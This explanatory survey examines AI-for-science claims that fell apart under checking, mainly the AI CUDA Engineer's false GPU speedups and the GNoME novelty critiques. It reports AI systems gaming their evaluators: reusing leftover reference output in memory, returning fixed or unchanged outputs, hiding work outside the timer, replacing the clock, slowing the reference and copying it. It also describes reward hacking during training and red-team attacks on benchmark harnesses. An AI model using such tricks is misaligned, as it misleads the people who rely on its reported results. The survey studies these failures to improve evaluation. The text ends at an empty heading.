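# AI-for-science claims later traced to evaluation flaws or inflated novelty

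## What a machine-made discovery claim has to show

Since 2023, companies and research groups have announced many discoveries by AI systems, including faster programs, new crystals and new constructions in mathematics. Some of these claims proved exaggerated or wrong when other people checked them. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, written by its AI CUDA Engineer. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that some ran at least 50 times faster than the standard versions. According to *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a memory exploit that let them skip the correctness check. In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals found by GNoME, a Google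 DeepMind system, and singled out 380,000 as the most stable. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, examined samples of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found that many entries were slight variations on known compounds.

METR's *Q* (2026), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient rewriting of a known algorithm. A discovery claim under this definition is partly about an object (the program is fast, the crystal is stable) and partly about what was already publicly known. A computer can often check the object's properties without human help, but comparing the object with existing knowledge is much harder to automate.

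### The search behind the claim

In both the kernel and crystal systems, a generator proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the best to guide the next proposals. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a version in which a search algorithm picks past candidates, a language model writes a new one from them, an evaluator program scores it, and an archive records the result. When both the candidate and the evaluator are programs, the loop needs no human intervention.

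Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the idea with the problem of drawing as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The traditional approach starts from a random drawing and changes one line at a time, keeping changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system they used, instead has a language model rewrite a program. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, the program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for a good drawing and is scored on the best one it finds. One call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of constructions that needs little computation, so the evaluator may have to judge far more objects than the number of programs suggests.

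The evaluator for GPU kernels is more elaborate. A GPU kernel is a program that runs one computation, such as multiplying two large matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, supplies a reference implementation for each task, which is a trusted program written in the neural-network library PyTorch. The harness, the code that runs and scores a candidate kernel, gives both programs the same inputs and checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance, since two correct programs can round numbers differently. Then it times them. The speedup is the running time of the baseline, the existing method chosen for comparison, divided by that of the candidate, so 2x means the candidate takes half the time.

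*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which language models write eight kernels per round. Other language models pick the four most likely to be correct, and the system tests and times those four on a graphics processor and archives the results. Up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, sorted from slowest to fastest, serve as examples for the next round. The system finally returns the best kernel in the archive. GNoME followed the same outline with a different evaluator. A neural network proposed crystals and predicted their stability, a standard physics calculation of their energy checked the predictions, and the results became training data for the next round.

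People set up these searches and judge the results. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, watched 11 mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve for three months. Each experiment began with a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve could not modify. A run could last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians didn't read all of this, and used the score chart, pictures of the best constructions and short summaries to decide whether they had found something. Reports of kernel searches are just as selective. *CudaForge* (2025), for example, gives the fastest correct kernel among all candidates for each task.

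### Why a search finds gaps that ordinary use does not

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug in the harness that produces a reported speedup of 100x, and no valid candidate does better than 3x. A programmer who writes ten kernels by hand has about one chance in a thousand of triggering the bug. A search that scores N candidates triggers it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N, which is 63% for 10,000 candidates and more than 99% for 50,000.

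One false report of a 100x speedup among 10,000 candidates raises the average by only about 0.01x, but the search keeps the maximum, which jumps from 3x to 100x. If anything, this example understates the problem, because it treats candidates as independent draws. In a real run, the search archives the exploit as the best result so far and gives it to the generator as a model to follow, so variants are likely to appear quickly.

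Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research found a real case in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026). They compared three search strategies on several tasks, running each strategy 40 times. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they all finished as early as possible. The validity check confirmed that the transactions in a schedule were properly ordered, but not that all 100 were included. With the strategy called AdaEvolve, two of the 40 runs produced a program that scheduled one transaction and dropped the other 99. It scored about four times higher than any earlier result. A researcher who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a 5% chance of seeing this, and one who ran it ten times would have had about a 44% chance.

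In the same experiment, the best program from a second strategy, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads in full. It scored about 13% higher than the best program that completed every transaction. This is perhaps more worrying than a fourfold jump, because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress and is less likely to make people suspicious.

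Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' scores on tests they could see with those on tasks the researchers held back. The share of cases with a gain on the visible tests but no real gain rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. This measure also counts programs that merely overfit the visible tests, but the increase is consistent with the arithmetic above.

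These failures require no intent to deceive, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Bäuerle and colleagues, whose participants ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, call such failures frequent. One mathematician found that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A reviewing model that looked for known tricks before each run caught many, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

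### Four things to establish

A discovery claim has to show that the result is correct, that the measurement behind it is sound, that the result beats the best existing method, and that nobody knew it before. Showing one of these does little to establish the others.

Correctness means the candidate does what the task asked. A schedule with only one transaction fails this requirement. A correct kernel has to give the right output on every input it may receive in use, not just the few used in a test.

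A program's measured performance can be wrong even when its answer is right. A graphics processor runs separately from the program that gives it jobs, so a harness can stop the clock before the work is finished. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists such timing faults among the common ways kernels get false scores. Chance can also distort scores. IBM's scheduling task drew a random workload for each evaluation, and a search that keeps the highest score will favour candidates that happened to draw an easy one. Oved and colleagues therefore re-evaluated the winning programs.

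A claimed improvement over existing methods depends on the baseline, and therefore on who chooses it. A kernel that runs in 2 milliseconds has a 10x speedup over a simple program that takes 20 milliseconds, but it is slower (0.8x) than an expert's library routine that takes 1.6 milliseconds. Mathematical results also need a baseline. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. The 36 matching solutions can be correct without improving on the best known result.

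Novelty is the requirement that evaluators most often leave out. An evaluator computes a score from the candidate alone, which doesn't show whether the same result has already been published. A few systems try to check for this. In *CliffSearch* (2026), language-model reviewers judge every candidate for correctness and originality, and a candidate must pass on both to win. The originality check depends on how well the reviewing model can recognize published work.

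Novelty is also separate from beating the best existing method. A kernel might run faster than every available library by using a trick from a ten-year-old paper, and a new crystal might have no use.

### Exploits and inflated novelty

An exploit is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing what was asked. The apparent gain disappears once someone fixes the flaw. With inflated novelty, the evaluator may have worked as intended and the result may be real, but the claim that it is new is wrong.

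The scheduler that drops 99 transactions is useless, but a rediscovered crystal is still a real material, and finding it again is mild evidence that the method works. Cheetham and Seshadri say in GNoME's favour that the compositions they looked at were credible enough to suggest the approach is sound, although they had yet to find a strikingly novel compound among them. Someone who can read code and rerun a test can expose an exploit without knowing much about the field, while recognising an old result in an unfamiliar form usually takes a specialist. A weak baseline fits neither category well, because the program works and may even be new, but the reported improvement is too large.

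In crystallography, an old result can look new. A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Its unit cell is a box of atoms that fills out the whole crystal when copies are stacked side by side. Its symmetry is the set of rotations, reflections and shifts that leave the pattern unchanged. Databases describe a crystal by its chemical formula, unit cell dimensions and symmetry, so two entries that differ in all three look like different compounds.

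One GNoME entry, AcEr3B24, contains actinium, erbium and boron. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that it has the structure of lanthanum hexaboride (LaB6), a well-known compound, with one actinium and three erbium atoms in a fixed order on the lanthanum sites. LaB6 has a cubic cell about 4.1 ångströms along each edge (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The GNoME cell is four of these cubes stacked to a height of about 16.5 ångströms, which lowers the symmetry. Chemists know hexaborides of many elements. It is doubtful that actinium and erbium would keep to the fixed order. If they spread over the sites at random, which crystallographers call compositional disorder, the correct cell would be the small cube.

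### Tests on samples and exact verifiers

A test harness usually checks a kernel by running it on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Passing does not prove that the kernel is correct, because a kernel that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass five random tests 99.5% of the time.

The choice of samples matters as much as their number. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about placing as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid. They prompted it for a program that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only perfect squares such as 16, 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently when the researchers ran it on other values of n.

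An exact verifier determines whether a candidate meets a formal specification, without sampling or numerical tolerance. This can be simple for a finite object. AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, beating the previous record of 110. There are 227,920 ways to pick three of the 112 points, and a computer can check them all using only whole numbers.

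A statement about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a p × p × p grid that wraps around at the edges. One of AlphaEvolve's constructions has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. They had Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derive such formulas with proofs, then compared each formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence. To be certain of one proof, they had another system, AlphaProof, rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

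An exact check can still accept invalid results if its specification is wrong. The validity check on the transaction schedules involved no sampling, but it left out the condition that every transaction must appear. Many fields also have no exact verifier. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by a reliable verifier is strong grounds for belief, but that this is possible only where such verifiers exist, as they do for algorithms, proofs and code. No program can settle in the same way whether a predicted compound will form in a furnace.

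## The AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025 and released its kernels at the same time, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could test them. By the next day, users of the social network X had found that one of the fastest kernels passed the correctness check without doing the computation. Sakana apologised within days and published a revised paper in September.

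### From PyTorch to CUDA in four stages

Each KernelBench task is a PyTorch module, an object that bundles a computation with its stored numbers, such as the weights of a neural network layer. In the first stage, a language model rewrites the module as a plain function that takes these numbers as inputs. Lange and colleagues found that models then had less trouble translating the code, perhaps because they no longer had to infer numbers hidden in the module. The system checks the new function against the original on random inputs.

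In the second stage, a language model translates the function into CUDA. The system compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the kernel fails, another model summarises the error and the first one tries again, up to ten times. Lange and colleagues reported working translations for 229 of the 250 tasks (91.6%) across all the models they tried, compared with about 62% on KernelBench's public leaderboard at the time.

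The third stage is an evolutionary search for faster kernels. For each task, the system generates ten rounds of four kernels, using two reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) and two conventional ones (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o). The prompts contain earlier correct kernels, measurements of what takes up their running time, and suggestions such as changing how the work is divided among the processor's threads. In a step called crossover, the system groups the kernels by code similarity, takes the fastest from each group and prompts a model to combine their techniques.

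One of the report's examples shows an ordinary gain on ResNet-18, an image recognition network. The first CUDA translation ran at 1.04x, and the search raised this to about 1.4x. Much of the gain came from merging two small steps, an addition and the replacement of negative numbers with zero, into one kernel, so the processor moved the data through memory once instead of twice. The translated program still called PyTorch's own routine for the heaviest computation.

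In the fourth stage, the system looks up kernels for similar tasks in its archive and adds them to the prompt. This produced working translations for 6 of 15 tasks that had failed before. Three of the six ran at PyTorch's speed, and the other three were between 33 and 100 times slower. Lange and colleagues estimate that each kernel costs about $15 and takes about two hours.

### The claims

KernelBench has three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 larger networks. Lange and colleagues reported that on 186 of the 250 tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The median speedup was 1.52x on those 186 tasks and 1.34x on all 250. The kernels were at least as fast as torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in optimiser, on 149 tasks. On the 50 larger networks, the median against torch.compile was 0.92x, which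 is a slowdown.

The announcement made much larger claims. It described kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations, and up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels, according to Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). On the project page for the kernel archive, Lange and colleagues claimed speedups of 381x for instance normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero.

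The project's median speedup of 1.34x means that half the tasks gained 34% or less. Of the 11 kernels highlighted in the report's tables, four exceeded 10x (21x, 57x, 84x and 85x), so "10 to 100 times" fits these four and little else in the tables.

One of the four was also suspect because DeepSeek-R1 had produced a kernel with a 112x speedup for the same task during translation, when the prompt asked only for a correct program. A plain translation can be faster than PyTorch, but a hundredfold speedup from one more likely means that something is wrong with the task or the test. Trying several models on 250 tasks and reporting the maximum was enough to produce such a result without the evolutionary search.

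Lange and colleagues wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code. They also warned that kernels needed rigorous checks before anyone deployed them.

### The memory exploit

When a program frees a block of GPU memory it got from PyTorch, PyTorch keeps the block and reuses it for the next request of a suitable size, without erasing the old contents. This saves time and is harmless as long as the code that receives the block overwrites every number in it.

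Sakana's harness ran the reference implementation before the candidate. With recycled memory, that order allowed the following sequence:

1. The reference implementation computes the correct answer and leaves a copy in GPU memory.
2. PyTorch marks the block with this copy as free.
3. The candidate asks for a block of the same size for its own output, and gets the one with the answer in it.
4. The candidate computes little or nothing and returns the block as its result.
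5. The harness compares this result with the reference output, finds that they agree and records the candidate as correct.

The harness has to keep the reference output for the comparison, so the recycled block must hold a second copy. This can easily happen when the reference works in two steps. Take the lower triangular matrices with rows (1, 0), (2, 3) and (4, 0), (5, 6). Their product has rows (4, 0), (23, 18). A reference might multiply the matrices and then, as a precaution, set everything above the diagonal to zero. The only entry above the diagonal is already zero, so the temporary result of the first step equals the final answer. PyTorch frees that temporary result once the second step is done. A candidate that requests space for four numbers and returns it without writing to it will then return 4, 0, 23 and 18.

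Testing on more random inputs would not catch this, because the reference code leaves the correct output in memory for each new input. A stricter tolerance would not catch it either, since the copied numbers match exactly. The kernel then gets a faster time because it skips work.

An accidental bug in a kernel can also produce a false speedup. For example, the kernel might start too few threads and fill only one corner of the output. The rest would normally be garbage, and anyone would notice, but in this harness it contains the leftover answer, so the error looks like an enormous speedup.

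### How outsiders found it

In the decisive test, users on X ran the two programs in the opposite order. When the candidate ran first, memory held no finished answer for it to pick up, and it failed the check. A correct kernel passes in either order. Lange and colleagues credit a user called main_horse with helping to identify the exploit.

The kernel that drew the most attention was listed as 150x faster than PyTorch but turned out to be about three times slower. Its reported running time was therefore too low by a factor of about 450 (150 × 3). The kernel was probably the triangular multiplication that the project page lists at 147x.

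Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that Sakana's original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way" (quoted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from 21 February). He also thought two benchmark runs with wildly different results should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana's own report supports Beyer's point. To see which parts of the system mattered, Lange and colleagues had rerun the search on triangular multiplication under several settings. They got speedups of about 2x with all four language models, about 4.5x with frequent crossover and 0.65x with less frequent crossover. They called the 4.5x speedup remarkable. The 147x result for the same operation was more than 30 times higher, which was a good reason to read the kernel's code.

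The Scaling Intelligence Lab credits Tri Dao, who wrote the widely used FlashAttention kernels, with finding a separate problem in the benchmark. Dozens of the tasks in KernelBench's first two levels take only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed overhead of starting a kernel can dominate the measured time. The ratio of two such times is a poor measure of how well either program computes, even if both give the right answer. The lab also points out that a kernel faster than the hardware's theoretical limit must involve an error, so a simple calculation can rule out some claims before anyone reads the code.

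### Sakana's admission

Sakana described the exploit in two ways. In the report, Lange and colleagues wrote that it had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree quoted on 24 February, Sakana wrote "in a number of cases", and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised to readers, said it had since strengthened the harness, and promised to revise the paper.

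Neither version gives the number of affected kernels. The report with the admission keeps the original results, including the medians and the speedups above 50x. It does not identify the affected kernels or give the medians without them.

Before Halfacree added the statement to his article, the article already mentioned that Sakana had thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. So the company knew about this kind of trick before its full apology. It is less clear whether Sakana had found the trick itself before the announcement or was repeating what users had just told it.

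David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, later gave a much lower estimate. Preliminary results suggested that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report. A gain of 10% to 100% is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

### The September revision

In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of the system, with newer language models, on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13x, well above Kevin-32B's, a model the company Cognition had trained to write kernels. After a closer look, Lange's team concluded that the gains came largely from loopholes in the benchmark. When they removed the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49x.

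They removed tasks whose output hardly varied and tasks whose reference implementation did needless work. They listed 88 such tasks, which leaves 112. If both figures are simple averages over all tasks, the 88 excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x. A few kernels can have a large effect on such an average. The paper includes two from contaminated tasks, with speedups of 51x and 124x. If the 3.13x average includes both, they alone account for almost 0.9x of it.

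The lists also cast doubt on the results highlighted in February. Lange and colleagues later excluded the tasks for all four highlighted kernels with speedups above 10x, as well as the triangular multiplication task. Instance normalization is not on the lists, so flaws in the task do not explain its claimed 381x speedup.

A kernel could be excluded even if its speedup was legitimate. The 51x kernel, for example, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one using a valid shortcut that the reference implementation lacks. For about 60 of the 88 tasks, the only reason for exclusion was that a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the reference inefficient. A different judge might have excluded different tasks, so 1.49x is best read as a rough estimate.

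Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. A kernel counts as correct only if it matches the expected output, to within a tolerance of 0.00001, across several input sizes, methods of setting the network's initial weights and random seeds. The harness runs each kernel 25 times to warm up the processor, then averages the time over 2,000 further runs. The tasks come from practical uses, such as a network that reads handwritten digits, a block of ResNet-18 and parts of the Llama language model. Some also cover the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a network's weights during training. KernelBench tests only the forward pass, which computes the network's output.

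The paper gives the best forward-pass speedup as 2.5x, but its appendix lists some higher values on the H100, including 3.4x for one of the handwriting tasks and 3.9x for a normalization step in Llama. A larger component of Llama ran no faster (1.00x), and a loss function ran slower (0.91x). Gains on the backward pass were small, at most 1.2x.

The strangest result is for layer normalization, another operation that rescales numbers inside a network. The kernel was 12.5 times faster than ordinary PyTorch but ran at 0.18x the speed of torch.compile, or more than five times slower. February's report had a milder version of the same pattern, with 7.8x against PyTorch and 0.69x against torch.compile. Users would presumably compare the kernel with the fastest version they already have, so it would be useless to them.

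It is tempting to line up the figures from February and September as before and after, but they come from different runs and measure different things:

| Run | Tasks | Measure | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | All 250 KernelBench tasks | Median | 1.34x |
| February | The 186 tasks where the kernel at least matched PyTorch | Median | 1.52x |
| September | 200 KernelBench tasks (levels 1 and 2) | Average | 3.13x |
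| September | The same tasks without the contaminated ones | Average | 1.49x |
| September | robust-kbench, forward pass | Best result in the main text | 2.5x |

The near match between 1.52x and 1.49x is a coincidence. The February figure is a median that leaves out every task where the system's code ran slower than PyTorch's, while the September figure is an average from a system with better language models.

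### What survived

The claim of 10 to 100 times speedups did not hold up as a general description of the system, but there was fairly good support for the more modest claim that language models can translate most PyTorch operations into CUDA and make many of them somewhat faster. In September, Lange and colleagues reported working translations for 95% of the tasks in the first two levels. Ha's range of 1.1x to 2x and the 1.49x average are both consistent with modest speedups. The 12 robust-kbench results on the H100 vary more, with six above 2x, three between 1.1x and 1.2x, and three showing no gain over ordinary PyTorch.

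The median speedups Sakana reported in February were probably less wrong than its headline claim. A median depends on the order of the results, so a kernel at 150x counts for no more than one at 2x. If ten of the 250 kernels had moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the median would have shifted by only ten places. However, this is an inference from how medians work, and Sakana has not published a corrected count to replace 186 of 250.

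Some evidence also supports the search method. On robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues compared their system with the best of 40 kernels that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without the evolutionary search. With the same number of attempts, the system did at least as well on every task except the forward pass of the loss function, where Claude reached 1.83x and the system 0.91x. This comparison is more credible than anything in the February report because it used the stricter tests, although it covers only 12 computations.

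Some of the surviving speedups also depend on input size or hardware. The search tuned each kernel for one input size. On other sizes, the kernels for layer normalization and one of the handwriting tasks lost some of their advantage, while the ResNet kernel kept it. The ResNet kernel's speedup fell from 2.5x on the H100 to 1.3x on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The status of the released archive is less clear. Lange and colleagues had described it as a dataset of more than 17,000 verified kernels, out of about 30,600 generated, and proposed using it to train other models. "Verified" meant that a kernel had passed the original harness, so a model trained on the archive could learn from exploits labelled as correct and very fast.

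Sakana has removed the original announcement. Its address now shows only the abstract of the revised paper, which does not mention the February claims. In November 2025, nine months after the apology, the project page for the archive still listed speedups of 381x and 147x.

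## How a kernel can pass the test without doing the work

Sakana's recycled-memory exploit is one of more than a dozen known ways to score well on a kernel benchmark without writing a fast kernel. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, includes defences against many of the same tricks, so the problem isn't limited to Nvidia hardware. The tricks exploit flaws in the task, the correctness check or the timing.

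### How KernelBench tests and times a kernel

For each task, KernelBench gives a language model the reference implementation and the code that generates the test inputs, so the model can read the exact size of the inputs and the range of their values.

The harness compares the outputs number by number. Earlier work did this on only five random inputs per kernel, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*. For ordinary 32-bit numbers the tolerance is 0.0001, and a kernel passes if every number in its output satisfies

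|reference − candidate| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |candidate|.

If the reference gives 2, an answer of 2.0002 passes and 2.001 fails.

To time a kernel, the harness places a start marker, the kernel's work and an end marker in the graphics processor's queue, in that order, and measures the time between the markers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran each kernel three times to warm up the processor, then averaged the times of the next ten runs.

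### Tasks with a fixed answer

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average of four such numbers is always 0.25, so a task that computes the mean of a softmax has the same answer for every input. A kernel can return that answer without reading the input.

METR found tasks like this when it re-evaluated KernelBench in early 2025, and its filter removed 43 of the 250 tasks. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the filter also removed tasks whose outputs were lost in noise of about 0.01, hardly varied between random seeds, or were uniform along a whole axis. Some recurrent networks failed because they carried their internal state from one run to the next.

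In KernelBench v0.1, the lab repaired the faulty tasks it could and replaced the rest. Some two-step tasks took an average and then applied softmax to the single resulting number, which always gives 1, so the lab changed the order of the steps. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged because real networks contain the same operations. To address the start-up overhead that Tri Dao had pointed out, the lab made many tasks much larger. The running time of one simple task, ReLU, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

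Some tasks still had fixed answers after the repair. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford found three whose correct output is always zero. One replaces every positive number with zero, then forces all numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which turns the negative ones into zero too. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly on all three tasks and got speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

No correctness test can reject these kernels, because zero is the right answer. Calling them exploits is arguably unfair, but their speedups don't measure skill at writing kernels. Zhang and colleagues dropped the three tasks from KernelBench's second level. GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup (the nth root of the product of n speedups) was 0.85x on the remaining 97 tasks and would have been about 0.98x with the three included.

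### Outputs that pass without the right computation

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone. KernelBench draws the test inputs for this task from between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and the harness reported a speedup of 374x.

Given −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9, the kernel should return three zeros, but it gets all three values wrong. The standard test never uses negative numbers, so the kernel would also pass on any number of extra random inputs from the same range. Li and colleagues test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, which would not expose the error. Inputs of a different size would not expose it either, because the kernel takes the shortcut only when the input measures exactly 4,096 by 393,216, as in the test, and otherwise runs a proper ReLU. Zhang and colleagues consider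 this condition a sign of deliberate gaming, and it is hard to explain as a bug.

The tolerance can also let wrong answers through. If the tolerance is 0.0001 and the correct value is 0.00005, an answer of zero passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that skipped the work and passed this way. They came from plain sampling of a language model, with no search or training that rewarded speed.

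Using lower precision is more debatable. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, so a kernel that converts its data to 16 bits can run faster. The kernel then stores one third as 0.33325, an error of about 0.00008, which is small enough to pass. Nvidia's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) generally counts this as an exploit but permits it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance.

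Some kernels do the work once and reuse the result. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes coding agents that reported speedups above 1,000x on part of a language model because the kernel stored its first output and returned it on every later run. Li and colleagues found a cruder version that stored outputs under the memory address of the input. When a new input had the same address as an earlier one, the kernel returned the earlier output. That output is usually wrong enough to fail the test, but in a few cases its error stayed within the tolerance.

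Another kernel showed a 104x speedup while reading garbage from memory. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the company's own account, says the kernel passed every check until Wafer added one for determinism, which requires the same input to always give the same output.

A kernel can also get the right answer by calling the reference implementation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that programs seen at the company Makora hid this. One program called PyTorch's routine and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. Others added zero or multiplied by one, threw away the custom kernel's output, put the kernel in a branch that never ran, or defined a kernel and never called it. Such programs run at about PyTorch's speed, so they don't produce large speedups, but they inflate the number of kernels a model appears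 able to write.

### Work the timer does not cover

A graphics processor can work through several queues of jobs, known as streams in CUDA, at once. KernelBench placed its two timing markers in the main stream. Suppose PyTorch takes 9 milliseconds, and a candidate puts the same 9 milliseconds of work in a second stream. The main stream is then almost empty, so the markers might be only 0.5 milliseconds apart, which gives a measured speedup of 18x. The harness waits for all streams to finish before it compares outputs, so the answer is still complete and correct.

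Li and colleagues encountered this while training CUDA-L1, a model that learns to write kernels by trial and error with speed as its reward. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) used extra streams in this way, and the overall speedup was 18x. If the other 168 kernels averaged about 3x, the 82 must have averaged almost 50x.

The team changed the harness so that the end marker waits for every stream. Their corrected speedups on an Nvidia A100 have an average of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. The median is probably the better guide, because the average covers all 250 tasks, including those METR had removed. One of the paper's showcase kernels, with a 64x speedup, is for the diagonal-matrix task that Lange and colleagues excluded from their corrected average.

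Users on GitHub found another trick in CUDA-L1's kernels. The program returned an object that looked like a finished output but did the multiplication only when the harness compared it with the reference, after timing had ended. Li and colleagues now accept only a standard PyTorch output with memory already allocated to it.

A candidate that runs in the same process as the harness can also replace the clock. If the replacement always returns zero, the measured time is zero and the speedup is infinite. A candidate can instead slow down the reference. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told language models to attack KernelBench's harness. One model located the reference program in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run, which produced a speedup of 93,862x.

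That model had access to the harness's source code. In 49 attempts on the same task without such access, no model found the trick. Public kernel competitions often publish their evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report exploits in these competitions ranging from altered timers to physically impossible scores.

### How common exploits are

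The most detailed count comes from Lin and colleagues. They had agents optimise the 235 tasks in SOL-ExecBench and flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions flagged | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work in a stream outside the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
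| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Without the debatable precision cases, the rate is about 8%. The real rate could be higher, since the team counted only what its automatic checks and a reviewing language model caught. CUDA-L1's 32.8% is not directly comparable because it describes kernels from a model whose training had rewarded the exploit, which gave the exploit time to become more common.

In *Kevin*, the paper on Cognition's model, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why training leads models to cheat, and why it should affect weaker models more. In early experiments, they often saw a much smaller model copy the PyTorch reference. They argue that a model too weak to write correct kernels gets a reward only when it cheats, so training reinforces the cheating.

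Training can reward copying the reference most strongly when few other attempts succeed. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the reference scores about 1.3. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training rates each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If one attempt copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight honest kernels also score 1.3 and the other seven attempts fail, the copy is only 0.9 above average and gets no more credit than the honest kernels.

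Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it still avoided doing the full task. When asked to combine several operations in one kernel, it wrote custom code for the easy ones and left the convolution, the part worth speeding up, to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't support a simple rule that stronger models exploit tests less. GPT-5.5 had the best overall speedup of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and it also wrote the ReLU shortcut. On 43 kernel tasks, *SpecBench* (2026) reports hacking rates of 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. It defines hacking as a rise in the score on public tests without a rise in the score on private ones, so these rates include ordinary overfitting. When Zhong and colleagues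 told models to cheat, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%, but this measures the models' ability to cheat rather than their inclination to do so.

Baronio's explanation may still be right if cheating depends on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly. GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel for 98% of the tasks, so it had little need to copy the reference. But it beat PyTorch on only about half of the tasks, and on many tasks a large honest speedup is impossible. A model like this would then be more likely to fake speed than correctness. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any.

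### Defences and what gets past them

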